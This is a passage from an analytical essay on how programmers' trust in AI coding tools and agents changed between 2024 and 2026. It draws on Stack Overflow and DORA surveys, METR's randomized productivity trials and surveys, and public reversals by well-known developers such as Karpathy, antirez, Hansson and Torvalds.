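This explains why trust can stay low while use is high, but not why trust fell. One possible cause is that the newest users were the most reluctant. In Stack Overflow's figures, 62 of every 100 respondents used AI in 2024 and 79 did in 2025. If the first 62 still trusted it at the 2024 rate of 43%, and 24% of the 17 newcomers did, trust among users would be 39%, four points lower, even though no one had lost trust. DORA's data don't fit this account well, because use rose by 14 points while trust also rose. However, DORA's 2024 figure for use counted people who relied on AI for at least one daily task, while its 2025 figure counted anyone who used AI at work, so some of its newcomers may not have been new.

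Employers may have pushed some of these newcomers to use AI. In 2024, 81% of DORA's respondents said their organizations had shifted priorities toward building AI into their products, and one interviewee warned that anyone who didn't use AI would "be left behind quite soon". In 2025 DORA asked people how mandatory they felt it was to use AI at work. Mandates would produce the pattern Stack Overflow found, because programmers who are required to use AI count as users whatever they think of it. But 28% of the people who answered Stack Overflow's questions about agents agreed that strict company rules kept them from using agent tools.

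Programmers may also have been giving AI harder work. DORA noted that AI tools had improved on many benchmarks over the year, yet the share of professionals with an opinion who rated them well on complex tasks stayed the same. This could be because programmers' idea of a complex task grew as the tools improved, or because they formed their opinion in 2024 and had not checked since. Agents, the tools best suited to large tasks, were too rare in mid-2025 to account for much of the change.

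Stack Overflow's preferred explanation was that users had learned how the tools fail, and it pointed to their frustration with almost-right answers. But 2025 was the first year it asked about frustrations, so there was no earlier figure to compare. Perhaps 66% would also have complained of almost-right answers in 2023, when volunteers were already removing plausible wrong answers from the site. Experienced developers did distrust AI most, but the gap was small, with 21% highly distrusting it compared with 18% of those in their first five years of work. Of the four explanations, reluctant newcomers and employer pressure need the fewest assumptions about people changing their minds. However, strong distrust rose from 8% to 20%, which looks like too large an increase to have come only from those two and the added non-users.

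DORA's data suggest that individuals who trust AI more also use it more. People gave such similar answers about how much they trusted AI, how much they relied on it and how often they turned to it first that DORA's researchers combined the three into one measure of "AI adoption". The researchers suspect that trust leads to use and use builds trust, though a single survey cannot show which comes first.

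In 2025, DORA found that people with higher AI adoption reported better code, more valuable work and faster software delivery. This partly shows that people who think well of AI also think well of their own results. In 2024, DORA had found that more AI use went with slightly slower delivery. In both years, AI adoption went with less stable releases, which is harder to attribute to optimism.

### The argument over skeptics

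On June 2, 2025, while both surveys were being prepared or under way, the programmer Thomas Ptacek published the essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django who writes about AI, linked to it the same day. According to Willison (2025), the essay drew 695 comments on Hacker News within two hours.

Ptacek was arguing against excellent programmers who believed that AI was a fad, like the craze for digital collectibles a few years earlier. He thought many of them were judging AI by tools they had tried months before, when they pasted code in and out of a chat window. An agent, by contrast, runs its code, so if it calls a function that does not exist, it gets an error message and corrects the mistake. The programmer still reads the result before accepting it, and Ptacek held that programmers had always been responsible for what they merged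 into a project. To people who found generated code dull to review, he replied that reading other people's code was part of the job. He conceded that the tools might take work away from programmers, and pointed out that the profession had spent decades automating other people's jobs.

Ptacek does not see distrust as a reason to avoid AI, because he assumes that someone will check its output. A Stack Overflow respondent who reported using AI daily and distrusting it was working much as he recommended.

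The more careful skeptics accepted that the tools could produce working code and asked how long it took to check. *The Futzing Fraction*, an August 2025 essay by Glyph Lefkowitz, who created the Python networking library Twisted, expresses this as a calculation. Each attempt with AI involves writing a request, waiting for the answer and checking it. Dividing the time this takes by the probability that an attempt succeeds gives the average time to a usable result. The tool is worth using only if that is less than the time needed to do the work by hand.

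For example, a programmer spends three minutes writing a request, two minutes waiting and ten minutes checking the result, and half of the attempts succeed. On average the job takes two attempts, or 30 minutes. If she could have written the code in 25, she has lost five minutes, and she may not notice, because waiting feels easier than typing. With an agent that runs the tests itself, she waits five minutes instead of two, but checking takes seven and four attempts in five succeed. The average drops to about 19 minutes, which is faster than writing the code herself.

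Ptacek and Lefkowitz therefore disagreed mainly about how often the tools succeed and how long it takes to be sure that they have. Ptacek's case is strong where tests catch most mistakes, and Lefkowitz's is strong where they don't, since almost-right code takes longest to check and the formula doesn't count the later cost of a mistake that gets through. That July, METR's trial showed that programmers couldn't settle the matter by relying on their own sense of time. The balance was bound to shift as models improved, and it could differ between two projects at the same company.

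Neither calculation covers objections to how companies trained the models or to what the models might do to wages. A programmer could accept that agents saved an hour a day and still refuse to use them on those grounds. Ptacek did not expect to convert many readers. After the first several hundred comments, he wrote that he had aimed to disturb a "static, unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments".

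### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post in February 2025. He described telling a model what he wanted, accepting its changes without reading them, and pasting in any error messages until they went away. He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects.

The term soon acquired a wider meaning. Gene Kim, who co-wrote the book *Vibe Coding* with the engineer Steve Yegge, defined it in his foreword to DORA's 2025 report as any coding in which "you don't type out code by hand". By this definition, a programmer who has an agent write a function and then examines every line is vibe coding, but by Karpathy's they are not, because they read the code. Professionals who argued about whether it was responsible to vibe code were often arguing about different practices.

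The narrow version offended many professionals because it skips reading the code, and their accountability depends on that step. If nobody has read the code, nobody can explain why it failed or say whether it leaks customers' data. Even Ptacek's defense of AI depends on programmers reading the code. Kim acknowledged that the wide version was dangerous too. He and Yegge had seen it lead to deleted tests, outages and lost code repositories. They compared it to driving a car at 50 miles an hour after never having gone faster than walking pace, and concluded that programmers needed to catch mistakes faster, with quicker automated tests, for example.

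Stack Overflow asked whether vibe coding, which it defined as generating software from prompts, was part of people's professional work. About 77% said no, including 5% who said so emphatically, and 15% said yes to some degree. Taken literally, the definition should have drawn far more yes answers, since about 14,300 people in the same survey said they already used AI partly or mostly for writing code, and only about 4,000 said they vibe coded. Many respondents evidently took the term to mean careless work and did not think it described them. In its press release, Stack Overflow called vibe coding a trend "for less experienced developers", but the share who said they did it at work was close to 15% in every age group from 18 to 64.

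## Expected, felt and measured speed: the METR studies

Most of the argument in 2025 about whether AI saved time rested on programmers' impressions. Between February and June of that year, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, checked such impressions against recorded working times. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in July in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

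### The 2025 trial

The sixteen developers who took part were all regular contributors to large open-source projects, and had worked on them for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

Each developer began by listing real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on that task. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. If AI wasn't allowed, the developer had to work without generative AI. Either way,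 developers usually recorded their screens, reported their hours, and sent the finished change to the project for its normal review.

Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by producing wordier code. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before randomly assigning whether AI was allowed, then measuring how long each task took.

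One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences was treating each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes. Because the developer did the fix only once, its time with AI is unknown, and METR could only compare averages across 136 tasks with AI and 110 without.

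On average, the developers expected a task to take about 111 minutes without AI and 85 with it, a saving of 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had saved them 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR had also offered 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts money to predict the result accurately from a detailed description of the study. Their predictions were further off than the developers'. The table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

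| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

A developer who spent 119 minutes on this task and believed that AI had saved her 20% must have thought it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI (119 divided by 0.8), when it would have taken 100. The developers probably knew how long they had worked, since their reported times and the screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown. They misjudged how long they would have needed without AI, which nobody can observe for a task finished with it.

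The raw averages differed by even more than 19%. Tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the coin had happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI against 106 for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast for the task without AI. The coefficient β then measures the effect of allowing AI among tasks that developers had expected to take equally long, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. A β of about 0.17 gives the 19%. The correction is fair because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the result of the flip could not influence them.

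The developers' forecasts correlated well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They misjudged how much time AI would save overall, but they had a fair idea of which tasks suited it. On tasks where they had predicted savings of a third or more, AI didn't slow them down, and the less they had expected to save, the more time they lost.

METR was more confident in this gap between belief and measurement than in the slowdown. METR (2025) described a debate over whether to title the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because the interval for the slowdown came close to zero but stayed far from anything the developers had estimated. The researchers also expected to find the gap in more settings than the slowdown. They still put the slowdown in the title because it was a real measurement in some tension with METR's earlier work, and they worried that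 playing it down would mean trusting their own views over the data.

### Why AI cost them time

The developers were free to ignore AI, so if they had judged correctly when it helped, having the option would not have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues therefore listed over-optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown. Of the 21 possible causes they considered, they also found support for four others: the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the unreliability of the tools and the models' lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. They warned that the evidence on any single cause was thin.

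Screen recordings partly show where the time went. METR staff labeled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting, checking output and, to a small extent, doing nothing visible. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then discarded the changes and wrote the code by hand.

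Lefkowitz's formula adds up the time these things take, and the developers in the trial seem to have left some of it out when they judged their own speed. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A programmer may reasonably prefer an easy two hours to a hard hour and forty minutes, though most of these developers thought they were also working faster.

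The result seemed to conflict with METR's own time-horizon estimates, which then put the length of task that AI could complete half the time at an hour or two of skilled human work. Those estimates came from tasks that software can score, and the projects in the trial had higher standards. In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task from these projects right but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules, and a human contributor would still have had to fix these problems.

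### Objections to the trial

The programmer lmorchard, who had just spent a month on AI-assisted coding, objected to the small sample and the narrow setting, and wrote that the finding "directly contradicts my experience". The trial's participants also felt faster than they were, so lmorchard's experience isn't strong evidence against the finding. But lmorchard may have been doing a different kind of work, and Becker and colleagues said their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects.

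Sixteen developers is a small sample. METR replied that it had randomized 246 tasks, not 16 people, and that several other ways of calculating the uncertainty gave similar or somewhat wider intervals. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two unusual people did not produce the result. These are good reasons to think the slowdown was not luck, but they don't show how other programmers would have done, and METR did not claim that its volunteers represented most of the profession.

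Many critics mainly suspected that the participants were not good at using the tools. Willison noted that their exposure to language models varied, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Domenic Denicola, a participant who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote that company policy kept him from using most of the leading AI coding tools at work, so he had practiced only on weekend projects.

METR had given everyone training and found that people who already knew Cursor lost about as much time as those who didn't. Excluding each developer's first few AI tasks, up to eight, changed the result little. The one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second participant told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and counting him among the experienced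 users moves their estimated gain to about zero. Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. METR accepted that it might, but added that heavy users could also appear to gain because they had become worse at working without AI.

METR largely agreed with the objection about familiar code. Developers lost more time on kinds of tasks they knew well, and less on tasks where they would have needed to look things up. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a specialized part of a project, saw "no way agent mode can do better than me". The result therefore applies best to experts working on large projects they know very well. They are a minority of programmers but include many of the people who maintain widely used software.

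The models in the trial were also soon outdated. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for testing current tools when many studies relied on GPT-4o or older models. But participants did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before stronger models such as Claude 4 Opus came out.

### A second trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 to see whether the results had changed. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, who worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones (METR, 2026). The design was the same, but the pay fell from $150 an hour to $50.

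The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so either group might have gained nothing. Posts about the study soon reported the larger figure as an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected them by noting that METR had called its data too compromised to give reliable results.

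METR's main worry was that more developers than before had declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 15 minutes each. Across all ten, AI reduces her time from 600 minutes to 465, a saving of 22.5%. But she doesn't want to do those three by hand, so she submits only the other seven, and the trial records no benefit. If a developer refuses to join, the trial misses all of that person's tasks, which has the same effect on a larger scale.

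METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That conclusion depends on developers knowing where AI helps them most, and participants in the first trial had been wrong about whether it helped at all. Their forecasts still give the conclusion some support, because they lost the least time, or none, on the tasks where they had expected the largest savings. So METR was probably right about the direction of the bias. Its size is much harder to judge, since developers' strong wish to keep using AI is not a measure of how much time it saves them.

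An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also estimated that AI saved time. The estimated saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. But TFD could only analyze tasks that developers had been willing to submit.

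METR also found problems besides missing tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the two times covered different work. Developers using agents often started on something else while the agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. The pay cut had probably discouraged some people too, though METR attributed most of the reluctance to higher expectations of AI.

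METR believed that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change and had to rely on impressions from conversations with participants, although its first trial had given people reason to distrust such impressions.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

Anyone measuring the benefit of AI also has to decide which tasks to count. Speed uplift is how much faster a person does a given task with AI than without it, while value uplift is how much more valuable that person's whole output becomes. The two differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks quicker.

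METR (2026) explained this in May with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. If she still splits her day equally between the two, she writes four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old set of tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new set would have taken 12 hours before AI and now takes eight, an uplift of 50%. The value of her work rises by something in between, because the 33% leaves out what she gains by doing more of the work that AI speeds up, and the 50% counts the extra pull requests as if she had wanted them enough to write them by hand. METR assumed that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so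 it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

The gap widens when AI helps more. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Measure of uplift | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value of the day's work | 41% | 124% |
| Speed on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The engineer in the right-hand column could truthfully report that she now does her work three times as fast, although her work is only a little over twice as valuable. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". AI can speed these tasks up enormously even when they are worth very little.

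METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its own employees had generated with Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work, and METR divided that by the time the employee had spent. The employees' estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. The person at the top of the range kept more than two agents running at once on average, which the 2025 trial could not have captured well because it was designed around one task at a time.

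The METR researcher behind the analysis considered these figures a soft upper limit on the real benefit. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, about 47% of the estimated hours were for work the employee would not have done without AI. The model's time estimates were also typically off by a factor of two or three, and were usually too high. When METR asked several employees how much faster they had been, all of their answers were lower than the calculated figures. The employees may have been correcting for programmers' tendency to overestimate their speed, which METR is known for showing.

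The ranking of old tasks, value and new tasks holds only if people know where AI helps them. METR acknowledged that people divide their time according to the benefit they perceive. A programmer who misjudged AI's help as the 2025 participants did might move hours into work that AI does badly. The value of the day's work could then rise by less than any of these calculations imply, or even fall.

### What technical workers reported in 2026

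METR tried to ask about speed and value separately in a survey it ran from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI.

METR asked three questions about value: how long respondents would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. Median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had designed two of the questions to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed, so the benefit people report from AI depends partly on phrasing, even when the question is careful.

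METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The recalled figure is close to what participants in the 2025 trial had expected, since saving 24% of the time means working about 1.3 times as fast. But those participants had worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. Different people answered the survey, and many of them did different work, so they may be right about their uplift in 2025, or they may be accurately remembering a mistaken belief. The forecast for 2027 will be easier to check if METR carries out its plan to survey the same people again.

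The gap between 3 times the speed and at most twice the value fits the idea that people use AI partly for less important work. METR had expected an even larger gap. Its researchers imagined an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The average speed uplift for that week is 3.9 times (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if hardly anyone needs the website. The gap may have been smaller than expected because few respondents work this way, or because many had speed in mind when they answered the questions about value.

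The medians probably describe keen users better than typical programmers. METR found respondents largely through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR also examined seven people who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It found public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. This sounds like sincere belief in the benefit, but METR treated the answer as weak evidence because no one had to pay and because employers gain more than employees from extra output.

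METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group in the survey, and METR offered four possible explanations. Staff knew about the 2025 trial, which might have led them to make more accurate estimates or to lower their estimates too far. They might do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to work that it helps with more. METR weakly favored the explanation that its staff were better calibrated. Staff may also have answered the survey at a much higher rate than people outside METR. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply to METR's email, the other groups would look more enthusiastic than they are, while the staff figures would include people with no strong opinion.

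### Comparing one model with another

By the fall of 2026, programmers willing to work without AI were even harder to find, and the models had improved again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Private evidence was not an easy substitute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

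Researchers can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

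With a fixed task, participants can't hold back the work they most want AI for, and no one has to go back to working without it. But the study has no group without AI, so the 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another and can't be compared with the 19% slowdown of 2025. The task also had a clear measure of success, the running time of a script, whereas the maintainers in the first trial had to satisfy reviewers who cared about tests, documentation and style.

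## The public changes of mind in the winter of 2025 to 2026

While METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI, several famous programmers announced that they had mostly stopped writing code by hand, or had started to trust agents with real work. The best-known announcements came in January 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Headlines described the programmers as converted skeptics, which fits some of them much better than others.

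### Four accounts

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, had long expected AI to remake programming but thought programmers had "at least a few years" left. In January he gave up that estimate and wrote that for most projects, writing the code yourself was "no longer sensible, if not to have fun". In the same post he said he loved writing software line by line and did not want AI to succeed economically. Willison (2026) recommended the post on January 11 in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* and called Sanfilippo brave.

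Sanfilippo based his new view on four tasks he had given Claude Code. It added support for international characters to his text-input library, along with a new testing system. It tracked down occasional, timing-related failures in Redis's tests. In five minutes, it wrote a 700-line C library for running a small language model, which ran about 15% slower than the standard tool. It also reproduced, in about 20 minutes, changes to Redis that he had just spent weeks on.

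The last job is the best evidence, because he knew what a correct result looked like. But he gave Claude Code the design document he had written for his own version, so the 20 minutes don't include the thinking that went into that document. The testing system is weaker evidence of time saved. He had always wanted one but could never justify the effort, so it resembles METR's "Cadillac tasks".

antirez worried about programmers losing their jobs and about a few companies controlling the technology. By the summer he was arguing that many programmers were achieving less because they still read the code. Yet he was checking every line that AI wrote for Redis, out of respect for its users, although he considered this mostly pointless. He also pointed out that he had been blogging about programming with AI since January 2024, and his estimate of the timing had changed much more than his opinion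 of AI.

Andrej Karpathy's reversal looks sharper. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why agents would need ten years, and he answered that "they just don't work". Three months later he reported that he had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to 80% agent coding in December. According to *Claude Code #4*, he called this easily the biggest change to his workflow in about two decades of programming.

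In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy explained why nobody could yet use an agent in place of an employee or an intern, but in the same conversation he called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. The headline of The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* wrongly said that he had called agents "useless" that month. Karpathy also oversimplified the change when he wrote, in a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

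In January he had many specific reservations about agents. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone working on code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk". He noticed that his ability to write code by hand was fading. He also thought agents mainly let him do more things, including projects that had not been worth the effort before, rather than the same things faster. In METR's terms, he was describing value uplift.

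David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, changed his mind about using AI to write code. In the summer of 2025, according to PPC Land, he said of editors with AI built in, "I can literally feel competence draining out of my fingers". He preferred to ask AI questions in a separate window. He said on his company's podcast, 37signals' *AI Revisited*, that he had also tried new models on real code every month that year and hadn't wanted to keep what they produced.

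At about the same time, agents began working on their own in the terminal, so they no longer interrupted his typing, and the models got better. He gave Opus 4.5 a bug in the latest version of Rails that he didn't have time to investigate. It attached a debugger to the running program, ruled out its first couple of explanations, found the change that had caused the problem and wrote a patch. In another test he asked five models to build the same small connector. All five versions worked, but he didn't like any of them enough to keep it.

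In *Promoting AI agents*, Hansson (2026) wrote that he was "nowhere close" to having agents write 90% of his code while keeping up his standards of quality. Some people online claimed to have reached that share. He wanted to supervise agents and review their work. By August he was more enthusiastic, and in *Endless execution* (Hansson, 2026) he declared that every idea and experiment was within immediate reach.

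Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and still decides what goes into it, changed his mind more slowly. In 2024 he called the AI industry "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality" and guessed that real uses might appear in five years, according to It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*. In November 2025 he approved of vibe coding for beginners but called it a "horrible, horrible idea from a maintenance standpoint" for real products, as Gizmodo's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Is Sort of Okay With Vibe Coding, Actually* reported.

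In January 2026 he said he had vibe coded part of a hobby project, a Python program that displays audio samples. This was a small concession, because nobody depended on the program and he wrote that he knew little Python. AI had slowed the developers in METR's study less on unfamiliar work of this kind.

Linus Torvalds's statements about the kernel came later and matter more. In May he said that in the previous six months AI tools "actually got good enough for a lot of people", and estimated that the last two kernel releases had contained about 20% more changes than usual, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. In July he wrote that AI was clearly useful, though that might not have been clear a year earlier, and that "Anybody who doubts that clearly hasn't actually used it." That goes too far, since the developers in METR's first trial lost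 time when they used AI, although with older models.

Torvalds still had complaints. Bug hunters using AI tools were sending him trivial fixes late in the release cycle, and it could take hours to establish that a reported bug did not exist. He also admitted that his earlier estimate of a tenfold productivity gain had been a guess.

### Programmers who weren't persuaded

Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, was furious at the same generation of models. On Christmas Day 2025 he received an unsolicited thank-you email written by an AI agent. He responded on the social network Bluesky, condemning the industry's use of resources and its effect on society, and objecting that companies had trained models on his work without credit or payment. He wasn't disputing what the models could do, so more capable models would not resolve his objections.

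In the fall of 2026 people used agents to rewrite the download tool curl in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In a comment that Willison quoted in November, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked, "Will these clones keep up?" He counted more than 300 changes to the real curl over the same three weeks or so, including a little over 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites had.

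Agents could copy the fixes across too, so Stenberg's question is partly whether anyone will bother to direct them for years. He accepted that the agents had produced the code, but doubted that producing it once was the hard part of running a project that people rely on. The January posts contain little evidence on that point because most describe jobs that took minutes or hours.

Others came around late and with little enthusiasm. In a Hacker News thread that bigwheels (2026) started about Karpathy's notes, a user called Macha listed tools that people had praised since 2023 but that had turned out to be clumsy or of little use. Macha finally found agents worthwhile in early 2026, but sympathized with programmers who ignored the news because they were hearing it "for the sixth time". Macha also now had to review changes that colleagues had generated and barely understood.

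### Did the tools change?

Fashion could explain some of these announcements, since so many people made them within a few weeks. The story certainly spread by imitation. On January 4, Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 "in November" as an inflection point, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5.2 until December. In May, *November Inflection* (2026), on software writer Martin Fowler's website, quoted his description and repeated the error.

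The holidays probably helped too. Willison (2026) recalled in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that he and many others spent December experimenting with the new agents and were ready to use them for real work by January. A programmer who had last tried an agent in the spring would have noticed most of a year's progress at once, and might have credited it all to the newest model.

Still, some of these programmers had run tests that fashion was unlikely to affect. Hansson had been repeating roughly the same test for months, and the result changed. Max Woolf, a self-described skeptic of coding agents, tried to stump Opus and Codex with projects that would have taken him months, but they kept completing them correctly. In a passage that Willison quoted in February, Woolf complained that he could not call the new models an order of magnitude better than those of a few months earlier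 without sounding like a "hype booster" and losing credibility.

METR's time horizons measure AI ability without relying on anyone's impressions. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the length of task the best public models complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, rose from about one hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026. The later figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the two aren't quite comparable. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling about every four months, or growth of roughly 60% between Karpathy's interview in October and his notes in January.

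Steady growth of that kind can still produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, and each attempt with an agent takes her 40 minutes of requests, waiting and checking. By Lefkowitz's formula, if 60% of attempts succeed, the job takes 67 minutes on average with the agent, so she is right to do it by hand. If the next model succeeds 75% of the time, the average falls to 53 minutes, and she should give the agent every job of this kind. A modest improvement in the model could therefore sharply reduce the share of code she writes by hand within a few weeks.

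Willison's experience matches this. Before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it wasn't clearly speeding him up, so he didn't use it every day. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right. He saw another turning point in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which could solve most problems by persistence if he gave it a goal and the right tools. He placed the next in September and October, when models became good at 3D modeling and at making fun games. In late November he was still deciding whether Fable 5.2 was another.

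If AI improves smoothly, an enthusiast should see a turning point each time it becomes good enough for another kind of work. The winter turning point got so much attention because it involved the ordinary coding that most programmers do all day.

### Agents were already spreading

Many programmers had switched to agents before the famous ones wrote about doing so. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, announced in June 2025 that he now mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off", as he recalled that December in *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025). He had switched to agents using models that Hansson was trying and rejecting.

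Traces of coding agents on GitHub show that Ronacher was not alone in using them. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects for signs of more than 50 agents, including the instruction files that programmers write to tell an agent how to build and test a project. They found that use had grown rapidly since March 2025, and that between 22% and 29% of the projects used agents by February 21, 2026. Anthropic had introduced Claude Code only at the end of February 2025.

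Newer projects were more likely to use agents. Otherwise, large and mature projects had adopted them at about the same rate as small ones, and some of the projects using them belonged to established organizations. Changes made with agents were larger than those people wrote alone, and many were new features or bug fixes.

The winter may still have been important, since the study's total includes the three months after Opus 4.5. More importantly, a project can count as an adopter because of a single instruction file, whether agents write 2% of its code or 90%. Karpathy would have looked like a user in both October and January, even though his way of working had flipped in between. In the GitHub data, agents spread well before the public announcements, which mostly describe people handing over a larger share of their work.

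### Why famous converts are a poor sample

Programmers who change their minds are more likely to post about their views than those who don't, so public posts can make a change of mind look more common than it is. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 well-known programmers come to rely on agents over a winter and 40% of them write about it, while only 2% of the other 850 write that nothing has changed. That produces 60 posts from converts and 17 from everyone else, so nearly four in five posts report a change that 15% of the group experienced. Karpathy himself guessed only that something similar was happening to a "double digit percent of engineers".

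The four programmers above are also unusually free to choose their own tools, and they largely decide what goes into their projects. Many employees can do neither, and strict company rules keep some of them from using agents. Decades of experience help too. Sanfilippo wrote that success depends on forming a clear picture of a problem and describing it to the model, and he was unsure whether young programmers who can't yet do this should work as he does.

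Some famous people also find agents useful because they have little uninterrupted time. In March, Willison (2026) wrote about Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who had been coding more since December. Willison thought agents helped people in "high-interruption roles", who can start one between meetings but rarely have a free afternoon to write code. An ordinary engineer with long stretches of uninterrupted time has less to gain from that.

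People looking for converts also found some whose change of mind had little to do with programming. In March 2026 Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI after Claude Opus 4.6 solved a mathematical problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison tagged the remark with the label he was using for the November turning point in coding agents.

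## Surveys in 2026: more use, firmer approval, less happiness at work

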